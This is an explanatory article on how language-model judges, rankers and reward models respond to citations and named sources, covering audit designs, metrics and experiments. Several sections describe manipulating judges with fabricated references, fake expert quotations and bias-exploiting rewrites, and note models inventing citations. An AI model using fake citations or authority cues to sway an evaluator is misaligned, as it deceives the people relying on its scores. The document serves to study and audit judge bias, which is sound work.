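# How language-model judges and rankers respond to citations and named sources

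## What a judge or ranker sees when an answer cites a source

Developers use large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from text to produce more of it, to assess text as well as to write it. An LLM judge scores an answer or picks the better of two. An LLM ranker orders documents for a query or chooses among them. These verdicts help determine which system leads a benchmark, which answers a new model learns to imitate and which pages a search assistant reads. Experiments have found that adding a citation, a reference list or an expert's name to a text can change the verdict even when the content otherwise stays the same. Whether such a change is a fault depends on what the judge can see and what the evaluation is for.

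### How a model delivers a verdict

*JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on extracting the judging ability of LLMs, describes three judging formats. In pointwise judging, the model scores a single answer. In a typical prompt, printed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model gets a question and a response and has to give some reasoning, then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, the model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, though some protocols also allow a tie. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists automatic model evaluation and learning from AI feedback among the uses of this format. In listwise judging, the model orders a set of answers from best to worst, as an LLM ranker does with documents. An evaluator can also put a reference answer in the prompt, which helps on factual questions where the judge's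 own knowledge may be unreliable.

A reward model condenses many such preferences into one number. Its training data consist of queries *q*, each with an answer *a*⁺ that a person or an LLM judge preferred to another answer *a*⁻. Training fits a function *R*(*q*, *a*) to give the preferred answer the higher value. The usual loss is −log σ(*R*(*q*, *a*⁺) − *R*(*q*, *a*⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, and it shrinks as the preferred answer's lead grows. Developers then train another model to write answers that *R* scores highly. *JudgeStealer* notes that a reward model usually offers no explanation and that its criteria come from its training data. If the preferred answers tended to have reference lists, the loss has no term that separates rewarding the lists from rewarding the reliability that may have come with them.

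Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on a judge's verdicts. In one experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the model wrote a group of answers to each instruction, a pairwise judge compared them, and each answer's reward was its average win rate against the others. Training took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. Either way, a model that learns from a judge that favors citations picks up the same preference.

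### One answer, plain and cited

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built a test set called TraceJudgeBench to study how judges treat citations. One of its questions comes from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining several facts: were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality? An illustrative pair, made to their description, would read:

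Without citations, a judge or ranker might see the answer "Scott Derrickson is American, and Ed Wood was an American filmmaker. So yes, they had the same nationality." The cited version adds "Sources: 'Scott Derrickson', sentence 1: Scott Derrickson is American. 'Ed Wood', sentence 1: Ed Wood was an American filmmaker." to the end of the same answer.

The block at the end repeats what the answer already contained. Experimenters measure the effect of a citation by tallying how verdicts change across many edited pairs, each consisting of two versions of a text that differ only in the feature under test.

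An evidential feature is any part of a text that signals support for it. The cited version above combines several, and an experimenter can add others one at a time:

| Evidential feature | How it could look on this answer |
|---|---|
| Source title | The names of the two articles, with no text from them |
| Citation marker | A small raised number after each sentence |
| Sentence identifier | "Sentence 1", with no title |
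| Retrieved snippet | The supporting sentence, with no title |
| Verification statement | "Both facts checked against the sources" |
| Link or reference list | A web address, or an entry with author, title, venue and year |
| Named outlet or quoted expert | "According to a film historian, ..." |
| Date | "Updated 2025" |
| Source label | "Written by an expert", attached from outside the answer |

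Zhao and colleagues separated some of these features by cutting down the cited version. One variant kept only the source titles, another only the evidence text, and a third only the sentence identifiers. An "empty shell" had the layout of a citation but no informative content. Another variant added length without citation structure, because a judge might prefer longer answers.

Unlike the other features, source labels can come from someone other than the answer's writer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) told judges that an answer came from an expert, a human, an LLM or an unknown author, and in other trials that it dated from 2025 or 1950.

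### What the text can and cannot show

An ordinary judging prompt contains the question, the answer or answers, and the instructions, but not the cited page, which most judges have no way to fetch. In the cited version above, the prompt therefore shows that the claim about Ed Wood has a citation, but not whether the article contains the sentence. Information from the judge's training may help a little with a well-known filmmaker, but probably very little with an obscure report published last month.

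A judge can detect some citation faults without looking up the sources. An answer may cite a work in its text but omit it from its reference list, or list a work that it never cites. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human raters were less likely to choose answers with such mismatches, and called this reaction sensible.

Other set-ups give the judge text from the cited source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way of training research agents, has a judging prompt that places the claim beside the cited snippet. *L-MARS* (2025), a legal question-answering system, has a verifier that reads the cited source for each claim. When such a verifier calls a claim "well supported", its verdict is based on the source, whereas a judge that saw only the answer is guessing from how the answer looks and whatever the model happens to remember.

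### When a preference for citations is a bias

Researchers use "authority bias" to mean an undue preference for texts with authoritative references or origins. Whether a preference is undue depends on which qualities the evaluator wants to measure. A workable definition is that a judge is biased toward a feature if adding it changes the verdict without changing any of those qualities.

On this definition, the same verdict can be right in one evaluation and biased in another, which is why Zhao and colleagues give citation display a "dual status". If only the final answer counts, the two versions about Ed Wood are equally good and the right verdict is a tie. If a reader's ability to trace the claim also counts, the cited version has an advantage. DEEPRUBRIC's rules explicitly give zero for citation recall to a factual claim that needs a citation and has none, so the plain version would rightly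 lose there.

Even when an evaluator is judging the evidence as well as the final answer, it shouldn't prefer every answer that displays a source. TraceJudgeBench has a question about where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled, and both candidate answers give Coahuila, Mexico. The answer without a citation presents evidence about a group called the Mascogos and explains how they are connected to the Black Seminoles. The cited answer displays its source but omits that connection. If only the final answer counts, the two tie. If complete support also counts, the answer without a citation wins. The cited answer could win only if the evaluator valued displaying a source more than making a complete argument, which few evaluators would want.

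Many prompts list criteria such as "helpfulness, accuracy and clarity" without specifying whether traceability counts. A judge that prefers the cited version under such a prompt may be responding to a surface cue, or may have read "helpfulness" to include the means of checking the answer, and the verdict alone doesn't show which.

### A bar-exam answer that scored 1, 7 and 8

Human experts have the same difficulty when their grading rules leave a gap. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council grade 15 essay answers, each out of 10. They then gave 26 LLM judges the same materials: the question, the official model answer, the grading regulation and the candidate's essay. The judges had no tools, so they could not look anything up.

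One question concerned a company whose shareholders had replaced its directors. After the company registered the change, but before the Royal Gazette published it, two of the removed directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The official answer is that the seller can demand the price from the company, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code bars a company from using its directors' lack of authority as a defense against a third party who acted in good faith.

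One candidate reached the correct conclusion on both parts of the question without naming Section 1023/1. Examiners A, B and C all accepted the conclusion but disagreed about the reasoning, and gave the answer 1, 7 and 8 points respectively. Examiner A treated the omission as fatal, while examiner B found the provision "implicit but not named". Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning, but no rule covers the omission of a decisive section. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5, and each mentioned the missing section.

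It is hard to call any of these scores biased, because that depends on what the exam tests. A low score for an answer that doesn't name the governing provision is defensible if the exam tests whether a candidate can find it. If the exam tests whether the candidate can reason to the right result, the section number only labels an argument the candidate has already made.

The LLM judges nonetheless tended to grade the three answers with this omission leniently. Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged 5 points or more on them, and none consistently matched examiner A's scores of 1, 1 and 2. Three answers and one strict examiner are weak evidence that there are two schools of grading. But general strictness doesn't explain the gap, because examiner A averaged 5.5 on the other 12 answers, not far below the other two examiners' 6.25 and 6.08. Agreement among LLM judges is therefore poor evidence that they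 are grading correctly, since they may only share one of several possible readings of the rule.

### Presence, relevance, existence and support

Discussions of "good citations" often run together four properties that can come apart.

*Presence* is whether a claim carries a citation at all. It is the only property a judge can check directly from the answer's text, but graders still make mistakes. In the English translation of the bar-exam answer printed by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, the only section number is 66, yet examiner A and all three of the models named above credit the candidate with citing Section 1023. On another answer to the same question, Claude 4.6 Opus wrote that the candidate relied on Section 1023/1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the candidate had not named it. Translation may explain some of these discrepancies. The graders may also have recognised the substance of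 a rule and recorded it as a citation.

*Relevance* is whether the source is about the subject of the claim. The title is often enough for a fair guess. An article called "Ed Wood" is relevant to a claim about Ed Wood's nationality, even if it doesn't mention his nationality. DEEPRUBRIC's prompt uses one label for both relevance and partial support, since it counts a snippet as relevant when some of the statement's key points come from it or are supported by it.

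*Existence* is whether the cited source is real. *CiteAudit* (2026) defines a hallucinated citation as a plausible reference for which no authoritative scholarly source matches all the essential details: title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year. Language models produce such references easily because real ones follow rigid templates. *GhostCite* (2026) describes the imitations as indistinguishable from authentic references. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found invented titles attached to real venues, and author lists assembled from surnames common in the field. Each detail looked right on its own, so a format check would not catch these references.

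Citations to pages that don't exist are common enough to matter to a judge. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten models and research agents from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent did not open, and 3 to 13 percent also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They took this as a sign that the page had never existed, and they call their estimates lower bounds. But their rule can also overcount, because it treats a real page as invented if the archive never visited it and it has since gone offline. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar mistake with court cases when it wrongly flagged as hallucinated 65.9 percent of the citations missing from CourtListener, a free database of court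 opinions with incomplete coverage.

*Support* is whether the source backs the claim, and assessing it requires reading the source. L-MARS's verifier labels claims as supported, partially supported, unsupported, citation unreachable or no citation, and has another label for its own errors. An unreachable source counts as a failure, so an invented reference cannot raise the score. The verifier and a human annotator sometimes disagreed even when neither had marked the source unreachable. On 35 such claims, their agreement had a kappa of 0.518, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

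People too sometimes assume that a citation supports a claim just because it is there. Users of *Search Arena* (2025), a platform for comparing models that search the web, favoured irrelevant citations almost as strongly as supporting ones. But *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, found that users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations.

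A cited source can also stop supporting an answer when a newer source replaces it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested judges on answers that cited internet standards which newer standards had replaced. The cited documents were real, relevant and once correct to cite. The judges received the title, date and abstract of both the old and the new document, and in some conditions a line from a record of replacements. In 24 cases the experimenters had deleted the replacement from the record, which then listed the old document as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations without the record and 1 with the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0. An official-looking line thus outweighed evidence that the judges could otherwise use. The test covers one collection of documents,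 and Shah and colleagues do not claim that LLM judges defer to records in general. They also suspect that the judges succeeded without the record partly by using a shortcut, because the judges seemed to treat a close resemblance between two documents as a sign that one had replaced the other.

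## How to measure the effect of a citation

The two answers in an edited pair should differ only in the citation, but adding a citation usually changes other things too. It lengthens the answer, may add a fact and often makes the tone more formal. A judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt from one run to the next. Most of the work in an audit, a systematic test of a judge for one such effect, goes into separating the effect of the citation from the effects of the changes that come with it.

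### Choosing texts and building pairs

The experimenter must first decide whether traceability counts, because that determines whether adding a citation should change the verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts edits by whether they change the correct verdict, not by how much text they alter. Changing "some patients" to "all patients" can make a true claim false, while a rewritten paragraph can be as correct as the original.

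The next choice is what the judge compares. In a head-to-head layout, the judge compares the plain and cited versions of the same answer, as in Zhao and colleagues' study. In a before-and-after layout, it compares two different answers to the same question, then compares them again after the experimenter adds a citation to one. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this layout in CALM, a framework that tests judges for 12 biases. The head-to-head layout detects weaker effects because the candidates differ only in the citation, but judges rarely see two copies of one answer in practice. The before-and-after layout shows whether a citation can outweigh real differences, so its result depends on how close the two answers were to begin with.

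A script can add the citation from a fixed template, which leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. A language model can write more natural citations but may also change other things in the answer. The model under test should not write the edits. Chen and colleagues use three separate model families to write edits, check them and judge the results, and have human annotators decide whether an edit changes the correct verdict.

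People also have to confirm that the versions are equivalent. Zhao and colleagues had two annotators compare 200 pairs of answers that differed naturally in how they displayed sources. Without knowing which answer had the citation display, the annotators looked for new facts and for mismatches in names, dates and numbers. Both called 183 of the pairs equivalent. If the cited answer was better in all of the other 17, and a judge rightly preferred it, those pairs would add 8.5 points to the measured effect.

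The annotators agreed on 92 percent of the pairs, but that is weak evidence of care when nearly every pair deserves the same label. Two people who labeled pairs at random, each calling 95.5 percent of them equivalent, would agree on about 91 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.07 if the disagreements split evenly. Zhao and colleagues leave it out because it drops sharply when almost all the labels are the same. In another 100 pairs, one answer left out or weakened a step of its argument, and both annotators preferred the more complete answer in 91 of them. This is better evidence of care because it shows that they could spot a difference when there was one.

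The judge needs a similar test, because a judge that called every pair a tie would pass an audit made up only of equivalent pairs. Chen and colleagues measure both invariance, *S*, the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the correct verdict, and sensitivity, *R*, the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict. They prove that neither limits the other, and a judge that always gives the same verdict scores *S* = 1 and *R* = 0. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With *S* held at 0.90 or more, the judges had an *S* of 0.945 but an *R* of only 0.319. Those edits did not concern citations, but a citation audit should likewise include pairs in which the plain answer is better.

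### Running the judge

The judge compares each pair twice, once with the cited version first and once with it second, because judges often favor an answer because of its position. A common check for this bias is to present two identical answers and see whether the judge still picks a winner. When Zhao and colleagues ran this check on two of their judges, all 1,600 comparisons were ties. Yet those judges' verdicts depended on the order when one answer had a citation. Position may affect their verdicts only when they detect a difference between the answers, so ties on identical answers don't make it safe to run a single order.

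The prompt should allow ties. Otherwise, a judge has to pick a winner even when the versions are equivalent, and a slight preference or a random choice counts as a win.

The experiment should also repeat some prompts unchanged, to show how much the judge's verdicts vary when the prompt stays the same. Ye and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.7, at which a model picks its words partly at random. Zhao and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which removes most of this variation, though commercial services don't always return the same output even then.

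### What each metric counts

The signed effect is the win rate of the cited version minus the win rate of the plain version:

signed effect = *W*(cited) − *W*(plain)

The signed effect of a citation is the difference between two win rates. It runs from −100 to +100 points, and a positive value means that the judge favors the cited version. In a before-and-after layout, the same answer is compared with its rival twice, once with the citation and once without. *The Silent Judge* uses a similar measure for source labels, called the verdict shift rate. The experimenters labeled one answer as new and the other as old, swapped the labels, and measured how far the verdicts followed the newer date. These measures show the direction of the effect, but they are averages, so a judge that rewards citations in medical answers and penalizes them equally in casual ones can have a signed effect of zero.

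The flip rate would reveal such a judge. Let *y*ᵢ be the verdict on comparison *i* before the edit, *ŷ*ᵢ the verdict after it, and *N* the number of comparisons. The term 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

flip rate = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*y*ᵢ ≠ *ŷ*ᵢ]

The flip rate has no direction. If a citation turns 10 losses into wins and 10 wins into losses in 100 comparisons, the flip rate is 20 percent and the signed effect is zero. It also includes verdicts that would have changed anyway. CALM addresses this by judging the unedited pair a second time, which gives a verdict *y*′ᵢ, and reporting two rates:

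robustness rate = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*y*ᵢ = *ŷ*ᵢ]

consistency rate = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ]

The robustness rate is 1 minus the flip rate, and the consistency rate is the robustness rate to expect if the edit has no effect. When Ye and colleagues added fake citations, GPT-4-Turbo had a robustness rate of 0.846, meaning that about 15 percent of its verdicts changed. Most of those changes could be noise, because its consistency rate was 0.856. This estimate is approximate, since the citation test used 150 comparisons and the consistency rate comes from the full set of 439.

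Comparing the two rates can also hide an effect. Suppose that there are no ties, that runs are independent, and that an answer beats its rival with probability *p* when plain and *p*′ when cited. Then:

consistency rate = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

robustness rate = *pp*′ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *p*′)

consistency rate − robustness rate = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

If the judge is evenly split on the plain answer (*p* = 0.5), the difference between the consistency rate and the robustness rate is zero whatever the citation does. A citation that raised the answer's chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent would leave both rates at 50 percent, though the signed effect would be +40 points. If the citation helps an answer that was already ahead, the robustness rate is higher than the consistency rate. This comparison works worst on close calls, where a citation seems most likely to change the verdict.

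*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, uses an attack success rate, which counts only changes in favor of the edited answer:

attack success rate = (comparisons lost when plain and won when cited) ÷ (comparisons lost when plain)

The attack success rate suits a study of manipulation, where the question is how often a fake reference can turn a losing answer into a winning one. It ignores comparisons that the answer won without the citation and lost with it. In the case above with 10 changes each way, an answer that first lost 50 of its 100 comparisons would have an attack success rate of 20 percent despite a signed effect of zero. Random variation also inflates the rate. A judge that picked winners by coin toss would produce a rate of 50 percent, because half of the lost comparisons would come out differently on a second try. Rerunning the lost comparisons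 without the citation gives a background rate for comparison. The experimenter also has to state whether an initial tie counts as a loss.

### An invented audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A judge compares the plain and cited versions of 100 answers in both orders, which makes 200 verdicts. Of these, 120 favor the cited version, 30 favor the plain version and 50 are ties. The cited version wins 60 percent of the verdicts and the plain version wins 15 percent, so the signed effect is +45 percentage points.

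The same +45 could come from 90 wins for the cited version, no losses and 110 ties, which would describe a judge that abstains more and never prefers the plain version, so an audit should report the win, loss and tie rates. Forcing the judge to pick a winner could also distort the result. If it gave all 50 tied verdicts to the plain version, the signed effect would fall to +20, and if it gave them all to the cited version, the effect would rise to +70.

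The average can also hide the influence of order. The cited version might get 60 wins, 15 losses and 25 ties in each order. It would have the same totals if it got 90 wins and 10 ties when it came first, and 30 wins, 30 losses and 40 ties when it came second, but the signed effect would then be +90 in one order and zero in the other. Running both orders balances the average, but the difference is visible only if each order is reported separately.

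When estimating the uncertainty in the +45, the experimenter needs to account for the 200 verdicts coming from only 100 pairs. If a pair has an unusually persuasive citation, both of its verdicts will probably favor the cited version. Treating all 200 verdicts as independent gives a 95 percent interval from +34.7 to +55.3. If the two verdicts on each pair always agreed, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the interval would run from +30.5 to +59.5.

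Resampling by pair avoids guessing how closely the verdicts agree. The experimenter draws 100 pairs at random, allowing repeats, keeps both verdicts from each drawn pair together, and recomputes the signed effect. After about 2,000 rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Resampling by pair matters more when each pair contributes more verdicts, and some of Zhao and colleagues' results rest on 1,200 verdicts from 200 pairs. Their main text describes resampling by pair, but their appendix says some intervals are based on "pair-by-order units", which would treat the two orders as independent and could make those intervals too narrow.

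Even a precise +45 doesn't show what the judge responded to. For that, the experimenter adds control arms, in which other variants of each answer compete with the plain version. Two invented outcomes for each arm show how the reading changes:

| Control arm | Signed effect | Reading of the original +45 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation to an irrelevant source | +40 | The judge mostly rewards the presence of a citation |
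| Citation to an irrelevant source | −10 | The judge takes account of what the source is about |
| Equally long addition with the same facts and no source | +35 | Length or repetition could explain most of the effect |
| Equally long addition with the same facts and no source | 0 | Length and repetition don't explain the effect |

A result of −10 for irrelevant citations would be evidence that the judge checks whether a citation is relevant, not whether it supports the claim. If the longer version without a source scores +35, crediting the citation with the remaining 10 points assumes that the effects of length and citation add up. Having the judge compare the cited version directly with the equally long uncited one avoids this assumption.

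### Length, smuggled facts and tone

Length is the hardest confounder to remove, because adding a citation always adds text. Meaningless filler is a poor control for length because judges penalize it. In Zhao and colleagues' test, judges preferred the plain answer to the padded one in 92.2 to 99.8 percent of comparisons, depending on the judge. These judges therefore don't reward extra text regardless of its content, but they may still reward extra text that looks useful, as a citation block does. Better controls add text that a reader could plausibly want, such as a restatement of the evidence without its source, or vary the length of the citation itself.

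Shortening the longer answer to control for length can also remove the feature being tested. Truncation would delete a citation at the end of an answer, for example. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried shortening answers in *BiasScope*, a program that searches for biases in judges. They first rewrote the worse answer in each pair to make it more attractive, which raised two judges' error rates by about 21 points on average. When they cut the rewritten answers to roughly their original length, the rise shrank to 2.2 points. Lai and colleagues conclude that length was not the main cause, since some of the effect survived. But most of it disappeared, which could mean that length caused most of the rise or that the cut removed the persuasive material.

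Limiting length in a dataset can also create a new bias. RewardBench, a test set for reward models, required the preferred answer to be no longer than the rejected one, to stop longer answers from winning. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was correct in 59.7 percent of pairs, so a judge could do better than chance by always picking it.

A citation can also add facts to an answer. "According to the 2021 census" tells the reader when the data were collected, and a source's title may state the conclusion. A judge that prefers the cited answer may be rewarding this information rather than the citation. Facts are more likely to be added when a language model does the rewriting. Lai and colleagues told their rewriting model to keep the original outcome as far as possible, but the share of "wrong" answers that matched the right one rose from 6.6 to 8.5 percent.

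Experiments that add a citation often change the tone too. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a language model added fake citations and academic jargon, such as "empirically validated", to wrong answers. It also rewrote the correct answers to be casual, hedged or unformatted. If a judge then picks a wrong answer, the cause could be the citation, the jargon or the changes to the correct answer. This is a reasonable test of whether a judge can withstand a combined attack, but it can't measure the effect of the citation alone. To separate citation from tone, an experimenter can write each answer in a formal and a casual style, with and without the citation.

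Editing existing citations avoids several of these problems because it hardly changes an answer's length or tone and doesn't change its claims. One experiment in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* kept the answers' text and citation markers the same and changed only the reference list, by altering publication years, shuffling the words in titles, or swapping web addresses between entries. This method shows whether judges react to the details of a reference, but not how they react when an answer gains its first one.

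### Edited pairs, two-by-two designs and regression

Edited pairs can show whether a citation changes verdicts, but if every pair contains a true claim and a real source, they can't show whether the judge would treat a false claim or an invented source differently. In a two-by-two design, true and false claims each appear with real and with invented citations. Let *W* be the win rate of the cited text against a fixed rival. If *W*(true, real) equals *W*(true, invented), and the same holds for false claims, the judge doesn't distinguish real citations from invented ones. The design also needs versions without a citation to show whether the judge rewards both kinds or ignores both.

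Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built a test set called AuthorityBench on this plan, with 110,282 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, each of which also appears without a citation. They measured how often models gave factually wrong responses to the claims, not which responses models preferred, so their results bear on judges only indirectly. Their general-knowledge claims came without citation details, so they borrowed authors, venues and years from the other fields. The "real" citations in that part of the test were therefore real but irrelevant, and comparing them with invented ones shows little about how a model treats a relevant source.

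Regression works with answers as systems actually wrote them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* fits a model to 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, once for the human verdicts and once for each LLM judge's. In simplified form:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁Δ*C* + β₂Δ*L* + β₃Δ*U* + group terms

*P* is the probability that answer A wins, and Δ*C* is how many more citations it has than answer B. Δ*L* and Δ*U* are the differences in length and in the amount of unique content. The group terms allow for differences between the models that wrote the answers and between kinds of question. The coefficient β₁ describes how the odds of winning vary with the number of citations when the other measured features stay the same. For the LLM judges, the analysis also included both orders of the two answers.

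The regression has no term for reasoning, and a system that finds better sources may also reason better, so the paper describes its results as correlations. The analysis includes only comparisons in which both answers had at least one citation and one answer won, so it can't show how judges respond to an answer with no citations or when they call a tie.

| Design | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
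|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs, head to head | Does adding this citation change the verdict when the content stays the same? | Whether the effect outweighs real differences between answers |
| Edited pairs, before and after | Can a citation overturn a verdict between two different answers? | How large the effect would be with closer or more distant rivals |
| Two-by-two | Does the effect depend on whether the claim is true or the citation real? | Whether relevance explains the difference, unless the design controls it |
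| Regression on verdicts | Do verdicts on natural answers vary with their citations? | Whether the citations cause the variation |

All of these designs require the experimenter to suspect in advance that citations have an effect. BiasScope instead searches for biases that nobody has listed. One model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to exploit a known bias, and the judge gives its verdicts with explanations. The first model then reads the explanations of the wrong verdicts and proposes new biases. To test a proposed bias, it rewrites the worse answers in a separate test set to exploit that bias, and the program keeps the bias if the judge's error rate rises.

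BiasScope's search begins with seven known biases, including authority bias, whose definition covers reliance on "cited literature", so it didn't discover that judges respond to citations. Its test for new biases also counts only increases in the judge's errors. If a judge penalizes citations, adding one to the worse answer reduces those errors, and the program records no bias. The test sets no minimum increase, so an edit that only shifts a few verdicts at random has roughly an even chance of passing the test.

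## Citations added to answers: rewarded, ignored or penalised

Experiments that add citations to answers have produced opposite results. In one study, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations in 86 percent of comparisons. In another, adding references roughly halved a model's score when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Other judges often rated the two versions equal. The studies used different judges, citations and prompts, any of which could explain the disagreement.

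### Invented sources and the judges of 2024

Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues ran an early test in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* by adding fake references to answers. Ye and colleagues credit that test with showing that fabricated citations can disrupt a judge's accuracy. They used the same method for CALM, with references to books, links and quotations from famous people.

GPT-4-Turbo invented the sources by filling in templates. A book citation had a surname, an initial, a year between 1990 and 2024, a title containing keywords from the question, and a page number. A link was a web address made of similar keywords. The quotation template included a famous politician or scientist, a year and the words "in an interview on the topic of", but no quoted words. A script then put the result in brackets at the end of the answer, so the answer itself could look like the famous person's words.

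Six judges picked the better answer in about 150 pairs, before and after a fake source was added to one answer in each pair. They could not declare a tie. The table gives the robustness rates, which are the percentages of verdicts that stayed the same. The last column gives each judge's consistency rate.

| Judge | Book | Quotation | Link | Average | Nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.8 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 90.6 |
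| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.1 | 84.1 | 85.5 | 84.6 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 92.5 |
| GLM-4 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 86.6 | 79.6 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 78.5 | 74.5 | 80.5 | 77.9 | 90.4 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo changed about 34 percent of its verdicts when an answer gained a fake source, compared with 9 percent when the answer was left unchanged. The gap between the last two columns is 24 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 14 for GPT-4o, 13 for Qwen2-72B, 9 for GLM-4, 5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1 for GPT-4-Turbo. With about 150 comparisons for each kind of source, each rate has a margin of error of 5 to 8 points either way, so the evidence of an effect is good for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B, and weak for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-Turbo.

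CALM also found stronger influences than fake sources. When the prompt included a statement that most people preferred one of the answers, only 61 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts stayed the same.

Links changed the fewest verdicts for all six judges. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because links are short and familiar to models, but they did not test either explanation. Some differences are also small. For GPT-4o, links changed about 10 fewer verdicts in 150 than quotations did.

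These rates don't show whether the fake source helped or hurt. The pairs came from several collections of preference data, including ones for code and role-play, where a book citation could look out of place and count against an answer. Ye and colleagues say that judges openly favored answers with citations, and they give one example, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo compared two answers about whether extreme poverty had risen or fallen in recent decades. It first preferred an answer that explained common misconceptions over one that gave World Bank figures. When the answer with the figures also included an invented link, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred that answer and praised it for "citing specific statistics from the World Bank".

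Ye and colleagues read this as the judge using the fake link to justify its verdict. But the World Bank figures were in the answer before the link was added, and the judge's explanation never mentions the link. The link may still have changed the verdict, but a single example can't establish that, because this judge changed about one verdict in eleven with no edit.

A later test, *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), shows more clearly whether statements of authority help or hurt an answer. It added them to incorrect answers, so a fall in the judge's accuracy means that they helped. The judges included reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving a verdict. Their accuracy stayed fairly stable on questions about human preferences but less so on factual ones. In one chemistry example, DeepSeek-R1 began with the correct judgment, then abandoned it in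 favor of cited misinformation. The paper attributes this vulnerability to reasoning models deferring to authority when they are unsure of the facts.

CALM's results might lead one to expect a different pattern. Ye and colleagues found that judges were generally steadier on factual questions, probably because one answer was clearly better. But they tested fake citations only on preference data, so this finding may not apply to citations.

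### References that halved a score

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked whether a developer could raise a model's benchmark score by stuffing its answers with references. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a 500-question benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. GPT-4o-mini was the judge and could call a tie.

Feuer and colleagues tried two methods of adding citations to answers. In the first, they added a list of real references to the end of each answer. They grouped the benchmark's 250 question categories into 11 broad fields, such as web development and data science, and collected academic papers, official documentation and tutorials for each field. The references suited the field but not always the answer. In the second, they tried to anticipate what the judge would find relevant. They collected GPT-4's answers to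 the same questions, chose five to seven references to suit each one, and spread these through the answer under test in a formal academic style.

Adding a list of references at the end of an answer reduced its score by 49 percent, and spreading references through the text reduced it by 48 percent. These are relative reductions, so a score of 20 would fall to about 10. The judge often called the references "unnecessary" and gave them as a reason for the lower score.

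The loss is large by the standards of this benchmark. In another experiment with the same judge, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer, for example by reversing a claim that something always held, and the loss was only 13 percent. The answers in that experiment came from a different model, so the comparison is rough, but adding references seems to have caused a far larger loss than adding an error.

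Feuer and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are robust to common tricks such as adding references. Adding references did lower the score, so it was a poor way to cheat this judge. But if the references changed nothing that mattered, an unbiased judge would have left the score about the same. A model that adds references to help its users could lose as many points as one that adds them to impress the judge.

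The penalty may also have followed from the instructions. The benchmark's standard prompt calls for concise answers and warns against excess. A modified prompt that Feuer and colleagues wrote for their other experiments also calls for a conversational tone and discourages "unnecessary or long lists". By those criteria, it is a flaw to follow an answer about one spreadsheet with a general reading list on data science.

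A general preference for short answers does not explain the penalty. When the researchers compressed a model's answers as far as possible, its score fell by 63 percent. In a test with four judges, conciseness ratings had almost no correlation with overall scores (0.11 on average), while style ratings correlated with them almost perfectly (0.999). GPT-4o-mini evidently rewarded long answers, so it may have penalised the references because they were irrelevant or broke the expected style.

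### Matched answers and newer judges

In TraceJudgeBench, Zhao and colleagues controlled the content of the answers more closely and used three newer judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. They built 200 edited pairs from HotpotQA and 200 from FinQA, a set of arithmetic questions about financial data. They also collected 1,000 natural pairs from HotpotQA, in which the two answers reached the same conclusion but already differed in how they displayed their sources.

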